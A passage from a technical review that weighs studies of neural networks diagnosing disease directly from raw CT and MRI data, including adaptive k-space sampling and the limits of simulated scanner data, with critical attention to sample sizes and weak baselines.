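He and colleagues used recorded CT data, which makes their study unusual. All 276 patients had a lung lesion larger than 2 centimetres and a tissue diagnosis, and the network had to predict whether the lesion was malignant. The raw recording of a chest scan is far too large for a network to process whole, and a lesion affects only part of it because the X-ray source circles the patient while the table moves. Four radiologists outlined each lesion on the CT image. The researchers then used the position of the source and detector at each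 moment to calculate which readings came from beams that passed through the outlined region. They extracted these readings, kept one in eight and halved the number of detector rows.

In 55 test patients, the raw-data network had an AUC of 0.782. Four published designs for CT images, retrained on the same patients, scored between 0.760 and 0.833. He and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between raw data and images, but a test this small could easily miss one. The raw-data network's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.592, which is little better than guessing, to 0.924, which is excellent. About 82% of the patients had cancer, so a test group of 55 contains only about ten benign lesions. Ranking one of them wrongly can change the AUC by up to 0.1.

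The group concludes that classifying lung nodules may not need image reconstruction or clinicians. Its own procedure needed both, because radiologists' outlines determined which piece of the raw data the network read. The headline gain of up to 0.12 for the combined models, which add the raw-data score to an image network's score, came from the validation group. In the test group of new patients, the best combination for each image network gained between 0.022 and 0.046.

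A larger study from the same line of work, *Breaking boundaries in radiology* (2024), returned to simulated data. It computed sinograms from CT images of 1,994 patients with solid lung nodules, then reconstructed a second set of images from the sinograms. Its raw-data network has one module for orientation, one for spatial detail and one that combines information across the whole input.

| Input | AUC |
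|---|---|
| Original CT images, three models | 0.866 to 0.878 |
| Simulated sinograms | 0.863 |
| Images reconstructed from those sinograms, three models | 0.822 to 0.840 |

In the simulation, as in a hospital, the image is reconstructed from the sinogram and can lose information in the process. About 14% of the measured nodule features, such as texture and shape, had a rank correlation below 0.8 between the original images and the second set. The advantage of 0.023 or more over the second set therefore fits the argument that reconstruction loses useful information. But the size of the loss depends on the reconstruction method, and a hospital's software may lose less than the method in the simulation. The original images, which came from a hospital's own reconstruction, gave slightly better results than the sinograms.

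### Early k-space networks

Some of the early work on k-space appeared in short papers for the annual conference of the International Society for Magnetic Resonance in Medicine. In 2020, Xiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Direct Pathology Detection and Characterization from MR K-Space Data Using Deep Learning*, reported detecting artificial brain tumours with 98.2% accuracy. The group took brain slices from 450 healthy people and added a blurred ellipse, as bright as the fluid around the brain, to half of the slices. It then gave the images a smooth, random phase and computed their k-space.

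The network was convolutional, and small convolutional filters suit k-space poorly, but it missed only 1.5% of the tumours and wrongly flagged 2% of the healthy slices. It also identified which quadrant of the image contained the tumour with 97% accuracy. Since the phase of the k-space samples encodes position, the network must have learned to use the phase. Its fully connected last layers, in which every unit receives every value from the layer before, would help it combine evidence from all over k-space. But every tumour had the same simple form, which made the task easier, and most of the tumours it missed were small. Xiao and colleagues did not run a network on the images for comparison, but list this as future work.

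The next year the group asked how little data would be enough. In *Deep Learning Pathology Detection from Extremely Sparse K-Space Data*, the simulated scanner followed one spiral through k-space and recorded 251 points, about 1.5% of the 16,384 in a full grid. Each point has a real and an imaginary part, so the network received 502 numbers. This time all its layers were fully connected. It missed 3.1% of the tumours and raised false alarms on 4.6% of healthy slices. Some mistakes came from pockets of normal fluid that resembled the artificial tumours.

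So few points were enough because a blurred ellipse is smooth, and nearly all of its signal lies at low spatial frequencies, near the centre of k-space. Even the smallest tumours in this second study covered 32 pixels. A real tumour may differ from healthy brain in its texture or its ragged edge, which a scan of 251 points would hardly capture.

In *MRI raw k-space mapped directly to outcomes*, Ravishankar, Bhushan and colleagues at GE Healthcare and GE's research laboratory provided the comparison with images that Xiao's group lacked. They used AUTOMAP, a method in which fully connected layers learn to convert k-space into an image without being given the Fourier transform. They attached a second network to these layers and trained the two together, so nothing forced the intermediate result to look like a brain, and it came out as an abstract pattern. This flexibility requires many weights.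 For a 128 × 128 grid, a single layer that connects every real and imaginary value to every pixel needs 537 million.

One raw-data network outlined the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. Its Dice score was about 0.83, the same as that of a network that read images. Another raw-data network detected scans spoiled by head movement with an AUC of about 0.96, compared with 0.98 for an image-based network.

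The group also changed the brightness inside the hippocampus to imitate the effect of metal. The image network then found the hippocampus in 13% of cases and the raw-data network in about 55%. Ravishankar and colleagues believe that the raw-data network did better because the artefact is confined to one place in the image but spread out in k-space. But the signal of the hippocampus is spread out in the same way, so spreading alone shouldn't make it easier to separate from the artefact. The raw-data network may instead have relied more on where the hippocampus usually lies. That would have helped it match the reference outlines, which the researchers made by fitting a standard brain atlas to each patient.

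### Outlining organs and tumours from k-space

*Reconstruction-free segmentation from undersampled k-space using transformers* (Zhang, Stolt-Ansó and colleagues, 2025) describes DiSK, a network that outlines the heart muscle from scattered k-space samples without making an image. Although an outline assigns a label to every pixel, the labels are simpler than an image because they take far fewer values and follow the smooth shapes of organs.

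DiSK is a transformer, a type of network that can combine information from any elements of its input, however far apart. It does this through attention, which calculates a weight for each pair of elements and uses the weights to mix their contents. This suits k-space better than small filters do, because each sample contains information about the whole slice. The computation grows with the square of the number of elements, which is prohibitive for the hundreds of thousands of samples in a film of the beating heart, so DiSK first condenses the samples into a fixed, smaller set of vectors. To draw the outline, it takes the coordinates of a point in the picture and uses the vectors to calculate the probability that the point belongs to each structure.

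The researchers trained DiSK on 1,000 slices from the UK Biobank, a large collection of health data from volunteers, and tested it on 100. Two older networks, LI-Net and Syn-Net, outlined the heart on the rough images that undersampling produces.

| Acceleration | DiSK | LI-Net | Syn-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.902 | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| 16 | 0.903 | 0.800 | 0.742 |
| 64 | 0.902 | 0.799 | 0.733 |

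DiSK's lead is large, but its Dice score oddly doesn't change when the data shrink sixteenfold. The researchers partly explain this by noting that the heart lies in nearly the same place and orientation in every slice, so a network can score decently by memorising a typical shape and position. The two image networks could do this too, which would explain their nearly level scores.

DiSK may also perform well because it can combine lines from the whole film, which the researchers suspect is a key to its performance. It can do this because most of the chest hardly moves between frames. Each film has 50 frames of about 80 lines. At an acceleration factor of 64, the scanner records only one or two lines per frame, which would give a network with a single frame almost no information, but all the frames together supply about 60.

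Tumours are a harder test because they don't have a standard position. *A novel automatic segmentation method directly based on magnetic resonance imaging* used scans of 285 people with glioma, a type of brain tumour that often has indistinct edges. The researchers computed k-space from the images and trained a U-Net to turn it into a map of the tumour. They then removed rows of k-space and compared the U-Net's maps with outlines based on images reconstructed from the remaining rows.

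| Share of k-space kept | Dice from image | Dice from k-space |
|---|---|---|
| 81.25% | 0.807 | 0.831 |
| 75% | 0.831 | 0.841 |
| 50% | 0.772 | 0.844 |
| 33.3% | 0.733 | 0.824 |
| 25% | 0.752 | 0.780 |
| 18.75% | 0.523 | 0.772 |

For the whole tumour, the k-space network scores higher than the image network in every row, and by a wide margin in the last. Differences of two or three hundredths mean little, though. The image network did worse with 81.25% of the data than with 75%, and worse with a third than with a quarter, which suggests that chance in training alone can shift a score that much. The image network was also given images full of aliasing, with no reconstruction method used first to fill in the missing data.

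With complete k-space, the network's Dice score was 0.857. The researchers compare this with 0.884 for the best entry in a 2018 competition and report that their network did better on the inner parts of the tumour. But they tested on a fifth of the competition's training cases because they had no access to its test cases, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

### KMAE and the value of pretraining

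Labels are scarce in medicine, but a network can learn a good deal about scans without any. To build KMAE, Li and colleagues started with a transformer that had learned to fill in missing k-space samples of heart films. Doing this well requires learning regularities in how hearts look and move. They kept the encoder, which condenses the input into a compact description, and replaced the part that writes out the missing samples with a small output layer, trained to classify disease or estimate a measurement. For comparison, they pretrained a similar transformer, a masked autoencoder, to fill in hidden patches of heart images.

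Both networks had to separate healthy volunteers from equal numbers of people with a diagnosed heart condition, and from people whose left ventricle pumps out less than half of its blood with each beat. With two equal groups, random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Input | Weak left ventricle | Heart condition |
|---|---|---|
| Complete images | 78.4% | 76.5% |
| Complete k-space | 68.6% | 75.4% |
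| k-space, R = 4 | 69.8% | 75.0% |
| k-space, R = 8 | 69.2% | 74.6% |

KMAE scored about one point below the image network in identifying a diagnosed condition and almost ten points below it in identifying a weak left ventricle. It was close to the image network in estimating age and the heart's pumping performance. In outlining the heart muscle, its Dice score was 0.884, compared with 0.941 for the image network. For that task, KMAE first completes the k-space and applies a Fourier transform, so it produces an image internally, although nobody has to look at it.

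Li and colleagues think undersampling may help, because it concentrates the network on the low frequencies that matter most. There is little evidence for this. The three k-space accuracies for a weak left ventricle correspond to 116, 118 and 117 correct answers out of 169, and for the other diagnosis complete data did best. A more useful finding is that accuracy stayed almost the same at eightfold acceleration.

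When the researchers also let the encoder adapt to the task, accuracy with undersampled data rose to 76.3% for a weak left ventricle and 77.5% for a heart condition. They report no image network trained the same way, so the higher KMAE figures can't show that k-space worked as well as images. The group believed it was the first to classify disease directly from k-space, but *Active Sampling for MRI-based Sequential Decision Making* (2025), a paper on scanners that choose which samples to record, lists a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues that had already done so.

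### k-MTR: learning k-space from images

k-MTR, the heart network that Zhang and colleagues presented in 2026, also relies on pretraining but adds a step in which images teach the k-space network. The group simulated k-space for 42,000 people in the UK Biobank, with nine slices and 50 frames each, and set aside 1,000 people for testing. Training has three stages.

1. **Masked pretraining.** One encoder learns to fill in hidden patches of heart images. A separate one learns to fill in k-space lines that an accelerated scan would have skipped. Neither needs labels.
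2. **Alignment.** Each person's complete images go through the image encoder, and the same person's undersampled k-space goes through the k-space encoder. Training pulls the two descriptions together and pushes the descriptions of different people apart.
3. **Fine-tuning.** The image encoder drops out. The k-space encoder receives a small extra network for each task and learns from labelled examples.

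The alignment stage is the core of the method. Let z_m be the description of person m's images and w_m the description of the same person's k-space, each a list of 128 numbers. The similarity of two descriptions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. For a batch of people, training reduces the sum

ℓ = −Σ_m log [ exp(cos(z_m, w_m)/τ) / Σ_n exp(cos(z_m, w_n)/τ) ]

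where n runs over everyone in the batch except m. A second sum with the roles of image and k-space exchanged counts equally. The constant τ, set to 0.1, makes the comparison sharp. If a matching pair has a similarity of 0.9 and a mismatched pair 0.5, the matching pair's exponential is e⁴, or about 55, times as large. With 256 people in a batch, the encoder has to describe each heart precisely enough to pick it out from 255 others.

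This match deliberately pairs complete images with incomplete k-space. To match the image description, the k-space encoder has to infer what the missing lines would have contributed, using only what it has learned about other hearts. k-MTR therefore needs complete images in training but no images in use. The reference values for its 12 heart measurements also came from outlines drawn on images.

Alignment appears to reduce error greatly. The mean error in estimating the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out fell from 6.1 percentage points in a k-space transformer without alignment to 3.1 in k-MTR. One passage of the paper indicates that the weaker network also lacked the masked pretraining, so part of the improvement may come from that first stage.

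The group also trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on complete images, undersampled images and undersampled k-space. The table shows the mean errors for four of the 12 measurements, with R = 4 for all undersampled data.

| Measurement | ResNet-50, complete images | ResNet-50, undersampled images | ResNet-50, undersampled k-space | k-MTR, undersampled k-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
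| Filled left ventricle (mL) | 6.58 | 7.35 | 9.57 | 8.15 |
| Left ventricular muscle (g) | 5.51 | 7.01 | 8.00 | 7.20 |
| Blood pumped by left ventricle (%) | 2.95 | 3.30 | 3.58 | 3.14 |
| Blood pumped by right ventricle (%) | 3.30 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.28 |

k-MTR is more accurate than the undersampled-image network on eight measurements and less accurate on four, including the top two rows. That is a modest return for three stages of training, since the network it competes with is a plain ResNet-50 reading pictures with visible artefacts. With complete images, ResNet-50 beats k-MTR on 11 of the 12. When ResNet-50 reads undersampled data in both forms, the image form wins all 12.

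For disease, the group compared k-MTR at R = 4, which uses a quarter of the data, with two transformers that read complete images. k-MTR's best result was for coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the vessels that supply the heart muscle, where it had an AUC of 0.737 against 0.708 for the better image network. But only 7.4% of the volunteers had the disease, or about 74 of the 1,000 test cases. With so few positive cases, an AUC in this range has a standard error of about 0.03, as large as the difference between the two networks.

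The other two labels in the test were "high blood pressure" and "hypertension", which mean the same condition, although the records give the first to 25.8% of the volunteers and the second to 20.8%. k-MTR beat the better image network on the first label, by 0.697 to 0.691, and lost on the second, by 0.710 to 0.717. This reversal suggests that k-MTR and the image networks are about equally good.

None of these networks is ready to diagnose patients. At the threshold the group chose, k-MTR's sensitivity for coronary disease was 0.5 and its precision, the share of alarms that are true, was 0.197. Among 1,000 people, it would find 37 of the 74 who have the disease and raise about 150 false alarms. Part of the reason is that the films show how the heart moves but not the narrowed vessels, which also limited the image networks.

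### Full data and sparse data

The next table lists the main comparisons. Each row has its own patients and measure, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Study and task | Data | Images | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, haemorrhage (AUC) | Complete | 0.972 | 0.951 |
| Gao and colleagues, lung nodules (AUC) | Complete | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| He and colleagues, lung cancer (AUC) | Complete | 0.760 to 0.833 | 0.782 |
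| *Breaking boundaries in radiology*, lung cancer (AUC) | Complete | 0.866 to 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Ravishankar and colleagues, head movement (AUC) | Complete | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Li and colleagues, heart condition (accuracy) | Complete | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| Lee and colleagues, haemorrhage (AUC) | One angle in nine | 0.909 | 0.942 |
| *A novel automatic segmentation method*, glioma (Dice) | 18.75% of k-space | 0.523 | 0.772 |
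| Zhang, Stolt-Ansó and colleagues, heart muscle (Dice) | R = 64 | 0.799 | 0.902 |

With complete data, the raw-data networks perform about as well as the image networks, though usually slightly worse. They should be clearly ahead if reconstruction were discarding much that matters for these diagnoses. With sparse data, the raw-data networks do better in every row, sometimes by a wide margin. One reason may be that a missing k-space line leaves only a gap in the raw data, but in the image it produces a false copy of the anatomy that the network has to tell apart from the real one.

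Weak baselines probably explain some of the margin too. The glioma and heart-muscle networks were compared with networks that read uncorrected images, but the U-Net study of haemorrhage found that cleaning the image first preserves accuracy even when the number of angles is cut sixteenfold. Raw data is also not inherently easier for a network to read. When Lee's and Zhang's groups gave a standard network either raw data or images from the same undersampled scans, it did better with images. The raw-data networks overtook it only after a redesign or long pretraining.

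The pattern for complete and sparse data recurs in recorded breast scans, but only for a network that forms an image as an intermediate step. In *Robustness of breast lesion segmentation under MRI undersampling*, Rotkopf, Schlimbach and colleagues (2026) found that a network working only in k-space had a Dice score of 0.28, compared with 0.52 for one working on images. A hybrid network with a Fourier transform in the middle scored 0.51 and outperformed the other two at sixfold acceleration and above.

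## Scans that collect only what one question needs

Most of the networks in the previous section read data from scans meant for making images, with part of the data removed afterwards. In a stronger form of the proposal, researchers design the scan around a closed question, so that the scanner records only the samples that help answer it.

The samples a scan collects should depend on the question, as the four-pixel line shows. A lesion that adds 2 to one pixel raises the first k-space sample from 40 to 42, so a scan for the lesion needs only that sample. A disease that changes the line to 11, 10, 9, 10 leaves the first sample at 40 but raises the second from 0 to 2, so a scan for this disease needs only the second.

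### One pattern for everyone

Singhal and colleagues (2023), in *On the Feasibility of Machine Learning Augmented Magnetic Resonance*, searched for a good sampling pattern for each disease and used that same pattern for every patient. Yen, Singhal and colleagues (2024) explain how this method, known as EMRT, works and use it as a baseline in *Adaptive Sampling of k-space in Magnetic Resonance for Rapid Pathology Prediction*.

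EMRT starts by training a classifier on k-space with randomly chosen lines missing, so that it learns to cope with any pattern. The random choice favours lines near the centre, where most of the signal is. The method then draws 100 random patterns of the desired size, scores each one and keeps the best. The score of a pattern s is

V(s) = average of log q(Y | S_s)

where S_s is the data that the pattern would record, Y is the correct label, and q is the probability that the classifier gives to that label. A perfect score is 0, and less confident or mistaken predictions make it more negative. Apart from a constant that is the same for every pattern, this is the usable information of Xu and colleagues, so EMRT picks the pattern from which its classifier can extract the most.

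The classifier filters the k-space data, applies an inverse Fourier transform, keeps the magnitude and passes the result to an ordinary image network. It therefore forms a rough picture internally, as Du and colleagues' system does.

### Choosing each line during the scan

A fixed pattern can't take account of what the scanner has already measured. Suppose a scan of the four-pixel line has to detect both the lesion and the uneven line. A fixed pattern must record the first two samples for everyone. An adaptive scan can stop after the first sample if it is 42, and needs the second only if the first is 40.

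In a real scan, this becomes a loop:

1. Record a few lines of k-space.
2. Estimate the probability of disease from the lines recorded so far.
3. Choose the line that should improve the estimate most, and record it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate is certain enough or the scan has used up its allowance of lines.

Yen and colleagues use reinforcement learning for the third step. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. The table shows how the main terms apply to their method, ASMR (Adaptive Sampling for Magnetic Resonance).

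| Term | Meaning in ASMR |
|---|---|
| State | The lines recorded so far, with zeros in place of the rest |
| Action | The choice of the next line from those not yet recorded |
| Reward | The logarithm of the probability that a classifier, now including the new line, gives to the correct label |
| Policy | The network that turns a state into a probability for each possible action |

If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the reward is −0.69, and at 0.8 it is −0.22. The program needs the correct label only in training, when it uncovers complete scans one line at a time. In use, the policy needs only the lines the scanner has recorded. Some diseases appear in fewer than 2% of the training slices, so the group showed the program diseased slices more often than they occur. Without this step, its accuracy dropped.

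ASMR collects the same number of lines in every scan, without stopping early, and only the choice of lines differs between patients. For a knee scan with 400 lines, 8% of k-space is 32 lines.

The group tested ASMR on eight tasks, using slices from knee, brain and prostate scans. On six of the eight, ASMR with 8% of k-space came within 2% of an image classifier that had all the data. The table compares the AUCs of ASMR and EMRT, both at 8%.

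| Task | EMRT | ASMR |
|---|---|---|
| Sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament (knee) | 0.885 | 0.938 |
| Torn meniscus | 0.913 | 0.947 |
| Other knee abnormality | 0.811 | 0.877 |
| Brain swelling | 0.821 | 0.868 |
| Enlarged fluid cavities in the brain | 0.894 | 0.906 |
| Mass in the brain | 0.824 | 0.877 |
| Other brain abnormality | 0.750 | 0.749 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.835 | 0.787 |

ASMR is ahead on six tasks, level on one and clearly behind on prostate cancer. The prostate collection was the smallest, with 218 scans for training, which may be too few to learn a good policy. EMRT has less to learn because it only chooses among 100 ready-made patterns.

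Adapting the choice of lines to each patient probably contributes less than the table suggests. When the group gave ASMR's classifier randomly chosen lines, again favouring the centre, the average AUC fell by only 0.013 for the knee, 0.020 for the brain and 0.023 for the prostate. ASMR's average lead over EMRT on the knee tasks is about 0.05. Most of that lead must therefore come from something else, perhaps a better-trained classifier.

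The prostate result is also far from what a screening test needs. At a threshold that caught 90% of the diseased slices, ASMR cleared only half of the healthy ones. A slice was labeled as cancer if a radiologist had given the lesion a suspicion score of at least 3 out of 5.

Du and colleagues applied the same kind of loop to torn menisci. Their scan begins with 16 random lines out of 320, and the reward for each further line is the improvement in the classifier's prediction. With 7% of k-space, or about 22 lines, the AUC was 0.780, and with 25% the system performed almost as well as a classifier given complete images. That classifier was probably easy to match, because ASMR reached 0.947 for the same injury in the same collection of knees, though on different test slices.

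Their policy began with a mixture of low and high spatial frequencies and later concentrated on particular high ones. When the researchers forced it to start with a block of lines from the centre of k-space, the AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.743. Those lines give the general contrast of the knee, but a tear is a fine detail, so the forced start used part of the allowance on lines that were little help in detecting one.

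Du and colleagues also trained a policy to choose lines for the best image, reconstructed that image and gave it to the image classifier. This did slightly better than the image-free system. It also did better than the same classifier with complete data, which the group attributes to the smoothing effect of reconstruction. In tests by Yen and colleagues, a policy that aimed for image quality did worse than ASMR, by 0.029 for the knee and 0.07 for the brain. But they gave the lines it chose to ASMR's classifier, without the reconstruction network that the lines were chosen for.

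### Disease first, then severity

A doctor who learns that a ligament is damaged will usually want to know how badly. *Active Sampling for MRI-based Sequential Decision Making* extends Du's method to answer both questions in one scan, using one classifier to estimate whether disease is present and another to estimate how severe it is. The policy earns most of its reward for better detection early in the scan, and for better estimates of severity later. The system reports a severity only if it has found the disease.

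For sprains of the anterior cruciate ligament, detection had an AUC of 0.893 with 10% of k-space and 0.902 with complete data. Grading had an AUC of 0.881 with 10% of the data but only 0.710 with all of it. Extra data can't reduce the accuracy of a perfect classifier, so the grading classifier for complete data must have learned badly. Only 1,120 training slices showed a sprain. Being "as good as complete data" is a weak standard when the classifier for complete data can perform this poorly.

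The misses deserve more attention than the averages. The test set had 107 slices with a sprain, 65 of them high-grade.

| Average number missed | Complete data | 10% of k-space |
|---|---|---|
| All sprains | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| High-grade sprains | 7 | 11.6 |
| Milder sprains | 8.0 | 5.2 |

The total hardly changed, but the sparse scan missed more of the severe injuries and fewer of the mild ones. Recording more lines didn't solve the problem, since at 30% of k-space the system missed 13.8 high-grade sprains. Du's group argues that the extra misses have to be weighed against a faster, more comfortable scan.

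The group estimates that the scan would take 16 seconds if the scanner sent a pulse every 2 seconds and recorded four lines after each. This covers the 16 starting lines and the 13 that the policy chose before accuracy stopped improving. All 320 lines would take 160 seconds at the same pace. But the policy chooses one line at a time and takes about 27 milliseconds per choice, while the four lines after a pulse must be recorded quickly, before the signal fades, so it might have to choose all four at once. The group also acknowledges that most scanners can't change their sampling line by line during a scan, although others have demonstrated this on a clinical machine.

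### Balancing the answer against the image

Compressed sensing reconstructs an image from few samples by relying on the regular structure of images. In task-adapted compressed sensing, researchers choose the samples to suit a task such as diagnosis. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Optimization for Task-Adapted Compressed Sensing Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, express the choice as a single quantity to maximise:

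I(Y;S) − β · I(X;S)

Here S is the recorded samples, Y is the answer to the question and X is the complete image. I(Y;S) measures how much the samples reveal about the answer, and I(X;S) how much they reveal about the image. With a negative β, training favours samples that also help rebuild the image. With β at 0, only information about the answer counts. A positive β penalises samples for revealing the image, which the group proposes as a way to protect patients' privacy.

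Neither quantity can be calculated exactly for real scans, so the group trains networks to optimise approximations. One trained model can supply a pattern for any sampling rate, but the pattern doesn't depend on the patient. The table shows results for knee abnormalities in simulated single-coil data. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how well a separate network could rebuild the image, with higher values meaning a closer match.

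| Pattern | AUC, R = 16 | PSNR, R = 16 | AUC, R = 32 | PSNR, R = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, evenly spread | 0.897 | 22.6 dB | 0.885 | 19.6 dB |
| Random, denser at the centre | 0.908 | 25.3 dB | 0.899 | 23.8 dB |
| Optimised, β = 0 | 0.921 | 25.4 dB | 0.916 | 24.0 dB |
| Optimised, β > 0 | 0.915 | 24.4 dB | 0.910 | 23.6 dB |

At 16-fold acceleration, the best pattern gains 0.013 over random lines that favour the centre. ASMR also gained 0.013 over similar random lines on the knee. For these knee questions, careful pattern design adds only a little, whether the pattern is fixed or changes with the patient. Any sensible choice of lines seems to capture most of the information that the classifiers use.

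Peng and colleagues also address how to tell when a scan has become too sparse, which the other methods do not. Their system produces 32 plausible outlines of the prostate instead of one. As the acceleration rises from eightfold to 32-fold, the outlines differ more, a warning that the data no longer determine the outline. Accuracy fell only slightly over this range, from a Dice score of 0.950 to 0.943. The best competing methods scored 0.964 at eightfold acceleration and 0.926 at 32-fold.

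### A three-second scan without an image

All of these methods still collect lines of k-space, which requires precise gradient coils. González-Cebrián and colleagues go further with Imageless Magnetic Resonance Diagnosis (IMRD), in which a network analyzes a one-dimensional signal over time. They tested it on multiple sclerosis, which leaves lesions in the brain's white matter.

Like the handheld device that the group proposed for hydrocephalus, the method relies on the different rates at which tissues lose their signal. The scanner measures only the total signal from all the tissues in a slice. Lesions have a decay time of 174 milliseconds, compared with 67 for white matter. After 150 milliseconds, white matter has 11% of its signal left, a lesion has 42%, and fluid has 92%, so a strong late signal could come from either a lesion or fluid. To tell the tissues apart, the simulated scanner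 sends 30 pulses of varying strength and spacing, which takes about three seconds. A convolutional network estimates the lesion volume from the 30 signals and flags the slice if the volume exceeds a threshold.

The group compared two versions of the scan. The single-spoke version uses one gradient and repeatedly records one line through the centre of k-space, which gives a projection of the slice onto one axis, much like a single CT projection. The gradientless version records no positions, so only this version avoids k-space entirely.

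The researchers simulated all the scans instead of scanning patients. They started with 17 digital models of healthy brains, called phantoms, added artificial lesions and calculated the signals from 55 slices of each. They trained the network on 15 phantoms and tested it on the other two, a total of 110 slices.

| Measure | Single-spoke | Gradientless |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.954 | 0.798 |
| Sensitivity | 92.1% | 82.5% |
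| Healthy slices flagged | 1.39% | 15.7% |
| R² for lesion volume | 0.791 | 0.985 |
| Largest missed lesion | 0.06 mL | 0.26 mL |

R² is the share of the variation in lesion volume that the estimates account for, with 1 as a perfect score. The paper's abstract gives an AUC close to 0.95 and an R² close to 0.99 in one sentence, but no version achieved both. The single-spoke scan is better at detecting lesions and the gradientless scan at measuring them. The gradientless network tends to mistake a healthy slice with a lot of tissue for one with a small lesion, because both give a stronger signal.

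The single-spoke AUC is exactly the average of sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold, (92.1% + 98.6%)/2. It therefore describes the final yes-or-no answers rather than the ranking of the scores, and isn't directly comparable with the AUCs of other studies.

González-Cebrián and colleagues then added much more noise to the simulation, and the single-spoke AUC fell to about 0.6. The gradientless scan tolerated the noise better, with an AUC still about 0.7 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 50, a tenth of the simulation's normal level. That normal level came from the group's own 0.072-tesla portable scanner, but the decay times were measured at 1.5 tesla, so the simulation doesn't fully represent either kind of machine.

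The main simulation gives all white matter one decay time and all lesions another, but decay times vary in real tissue. In a harder test, the researchers drew separate values for each slice from published ranges. Two neural networks and a physics-based method that estimates the decay times had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74. A simpler physics-based method that assumes fixed decay times fell to an AUC of 0.50 and flagged 97% of healthy slices. The method with the highest AUC still flagged 45% of them.

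This test covered only the gradientless scan, so the fair baseline is that scan's AUC of 0.80. Nobody knows how far the single-spoke result of 0.95 would fall in the same test. The group describes the work as an early demonstration that is far from ready for use, and three of its members hold a patent on the method.

### From slices to patients

A false-positive rate of 1.39% sounds low, but it applies to one slice, and each phantom brain has 55. If errors in different slices are independent, the chance that a healthy brain sets off at least one false alarm is

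1 − (1 − 0.0139)^55 ≈ 0.54

More than half of healthy people would get a false alarm, and at the gradientless rate of 15.7%, almost all of them would. To limit false alarms to 10% of healthy brains, the network would have to flag no more than about one healthy slice in 520.

The assumption that errors are independent is probably too pessimistic. Neighbouring slices show nearly the same anatomy, so errors tend to occur together and would affect fewer people. The small size of the test creates much more uncertainty. The 1.39% rate comes from one false alarm in 72 healthy slices, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04% to 7.5%. If errors were independent, between 2% and 99% of healthy brains would have at least one false alarm. The test also included no whole healthy brain, because the researchers chose at random between the healthy and diseased versions of each slice.

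The knee studies also report results per slice. With 8% of k-space, ASMR wrongly flagged 14.7% of slices without a torn meniscus, and each knee has about 36 slices. If errors were independent across slices, more than 99% of healthy knees would have at least one false alarm. A practical system would have to combine the evidence from all slices before raising an alarm, for example by adding up the estimated lesion volumes. Yen and colleagues worked with single slices because they had too few complete scans to train on.

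### What is left to look at

A radiologist who doubts the answer from a scan this sparse may have only an image that doesn't show the disease to check it against. Yen and colleagues cite a competition in which abnormalities began to disappear from images reconstructed from 12.5% of k-space, and ASMR's main result uses only 8%. The answer may also become unreliable at such low sampling rates, as some of k-MTR's did at 16-fold undersampling.

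Choosing samples to answer one question can make the image even worse. Skipping central lines to look for a tear loses some of the contrast that a reader needs. Peng and colleagues' method is designed to make the image harder to recover when β is positive, although at 16-fold acceleration this lowers image quality by only 1 decibel. No software could make an image from a gradientless scan, because the signal contains no information about position. The network may estimate that a slice contains 1 millilitre of lesion, but it can't locate the lesion.

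If the sparse scan runs on an ordinary MRI machine, the scanner could record the remaining lines after a positive answer, while the patient is still inside. After a negative answer, the patient would leave without an image, and a disease the question didn't cover would go unnoticed.

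## Whether results on simulated raw data hold on real scanners

Most of the networks described so far learned from simulated raw data, because hospitals seldom keep real raw data. For MRI, *Phase-map synthesis from magnitude-only MR images using conditional score-based diffusion models* (Sahin, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives storage space and patient privacy as the reasons. Lee and colleagues likewise couldn't retrieve the CT projection data of past patients.

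Few public collections of recorded k-space include diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues simulated the scans for k-MTR because the open heart collections, OCMR and CMRxRecon, lack clinical annotations. The fastMRI knee data are an exception because Zhao's group added labels, which allowed Du's and Yen's groups to use them.

Simulated data is a reasonable way to find out whether a network can learn from k-space at all, but a poor way to estimate how accurate it would be in a hospital. When the training and test data come from the same simulation, an error in the simulation affects both, so the test can't reveal it.

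### What a simulation leaves out

Stored MRI images have no phase, so the k-space computed from them differs from what the scanner recorded. Suppose a healthy line has four pixels of magnitude 10, and a disturbance in the magnetic field turns the phase of the second pixel by 90°. The pixels are then 10, 10i, 10, 10, and the scanner records 30 + 10i, 10 + 10i, 10 − 10i and −10 − 10i. The hospital stores only the magnitudes 10, 10, 10, 10, from which a researcher would compute 40, 0, 0, 0. Real phase usually changes more gradually, but a network that had seen only simulated healthy lines could easily mistake the recorded line for a diseased one.

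The missing phase also makes undersampling look easier than it is. The k-space of a magnitude image is symmetrical, so each line determines its mirror image on the other side of the centre. If a simulated scan keeps each line with a probability of one in four, it has a 1 − (3/4)², or about 44%, chance of keeping a given line or its mirror image. A nominal acceleration of 4 is then effectively about 2.3.

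To avoid this, Zhang's group gave its heart images an invented phase that varied smoothly. Sahin and colleagues tested how well invented phase works by training a reconstruction network on versions of the same knee and brain images with different kinds of phase. They then ran it on recorded k-space, reduced to a single channel, from 40 knee patients and 196 brain patients. At low acceleration, the network trained with smooth random phase did about as well as the one trained with real phase, but at higher acceleration its images became much worse. Phase from a generator that had learned from real examples worked almost as well as real phase throughout. The study tested reconstruction, and k-MTR's phase model was not identical, but the result is a reason to doubt that k-MTR would be as accurate at high acceleration on data from a real scanner.

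Rotkopf and colleagues list other features of recorded k-space that simulations usually lack. The noise is correlated, partly because neighbouring coils pick up some of the same noise from the body. Each coil's uneven sensitivity also affects the signal it records. The gradients are imperfect, so the scanner doesn't sample k-space at exactly the intended positions.

Patient movement also makes real data differ from simulated data. A scanner records k-space lines one after another, so if the patient moves, the early and late lines are recorded with the body in different positions. A simulation computes all the lines from one finished image, so they are consistent with each other.

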